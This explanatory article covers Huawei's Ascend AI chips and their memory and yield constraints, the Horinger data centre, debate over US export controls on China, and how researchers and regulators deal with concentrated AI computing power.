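Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei were limited to Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay at around 1% through 2028.

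Huawei has designed its chips around these shortages. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor, which can do 2 petaFLOP/s in FP4. The 950PR probably uses a slower but more plentiful kind of memory, which delivers 1.6 TB/s, so a program has to do 1,250 FLOP per byte to keep the chip busy. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, which easily exceeds that. The 950DT uses scarce HBM that delivers 4 TB/s, which lowers the threshold to 500 FLOP per byte and makes the chip better suited to decode.

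The processor itself is smaller than before. The chance that a piece of silicon has no defects is roughly

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two pieces of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 uses two of about 400 mm². If D were 0.2, about 26% of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. This matters more to Huawei now that it relies on the Chinese factory company SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

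Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910C chips, whereas Nvidia's rack has 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as a Blackwell GPU, so the system is almost twice as fast as Nvidia's. CloudMatrix needs much more electricity for the same work, which is easier to accept in a country with abundant power.

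Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what this approach achieves. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. The data centre is probably one of the largest for AI in China, but has only about 7% of the capacity they give for Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

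Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts excluding cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A GB300 is rated at up to 0.56 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if servers and cooling double that to 1.1 kilowatts, Horinger uses nearly twice as much. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### Do the controls slow China down or help its chipmakers?

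Critics say the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to improve. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that Huawei and Cambricon will benefit, and that developers could become less dependent on CUDA. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and the H800's slow links had already influenced the design of V3.

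However, better co-design has not made up for the missing chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Ascend chips were reportedly used in training V4, but that Huawei did not specify the stage in its announcement. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

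Lifting the controls would probably help Chinese AI more than it would hurt Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

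The controls therefore seem to have both limited China's computing power and given its companies a strong reason to co-design models and chips. The limit on computing power has been the larger effect so far, but the gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing power. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open models, many of them Chinese, only about four months behind the frontier. Rented and smuggled chips, and techniques that Chinese developers learned from American models, may partly explain this.

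The balance could change after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which would let it fit more transistors on a chip without the ASML machines it cannot buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked design.

### What university researchers can still do

Training a model the size of Llama 3 70B takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A university group with eight H100s, each running at 450 trillion FLOP/s, would need about 55 years. The 98,304 GPUs in Meta's test could do it in less than two days. The university group could train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens in about nine hours, so small experiments are still practical. But their results may not show the benefit of ideas whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

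Public computing gives researchers some access to AI hardware. Swiss universities trained *Apertus*, with up to 70 billion weights, on a national supercomputer, and in 2024 the US government began a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing from public agencies and companies. Open-weight models also let academics study systems they could not have trained themselves. But academics still depend on companies to release these models, and they usually cannot see the training data or repeat the training.

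### Regulating AI through its chips

Chips are easier to regulate than algorithms because they are physical objects that regulators can count, and few factories can make them. Since five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, rules for those five would cover most large training runs. A government could require them to report unusually large computing jobs or to check who their customers are.

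Some laws already use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide whether it needs more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators can estimate this figure before anyone has tested the model, but co-design makes it a less reliable guide to what the model can do. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on most tests, even though its training took only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and so fell below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer.

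The same chokepoints give a few companies and governments power over everyone else. The US government issued its November rule without the usual public consultation, and the rule affects buyers in Malaysia and Brazil who had no say in it. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Any government that can stop dangerous training runs by restricting hardware can also use that power to protect its own companies or pressure other countries.

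Smuggling also weakens the case for regulation. Control over a few factories makes it easy to limit production, but regulators can lose track of chips once a company sells them. Large data centres are easier to find, as the satellite study of Horinger shows, so rules for large training runs are likely to work better than trying to track every chip.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a limited time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Cooperation among these democracies could spread control across more governments, but countries outside the group would still depend on decisions they cannot influence.
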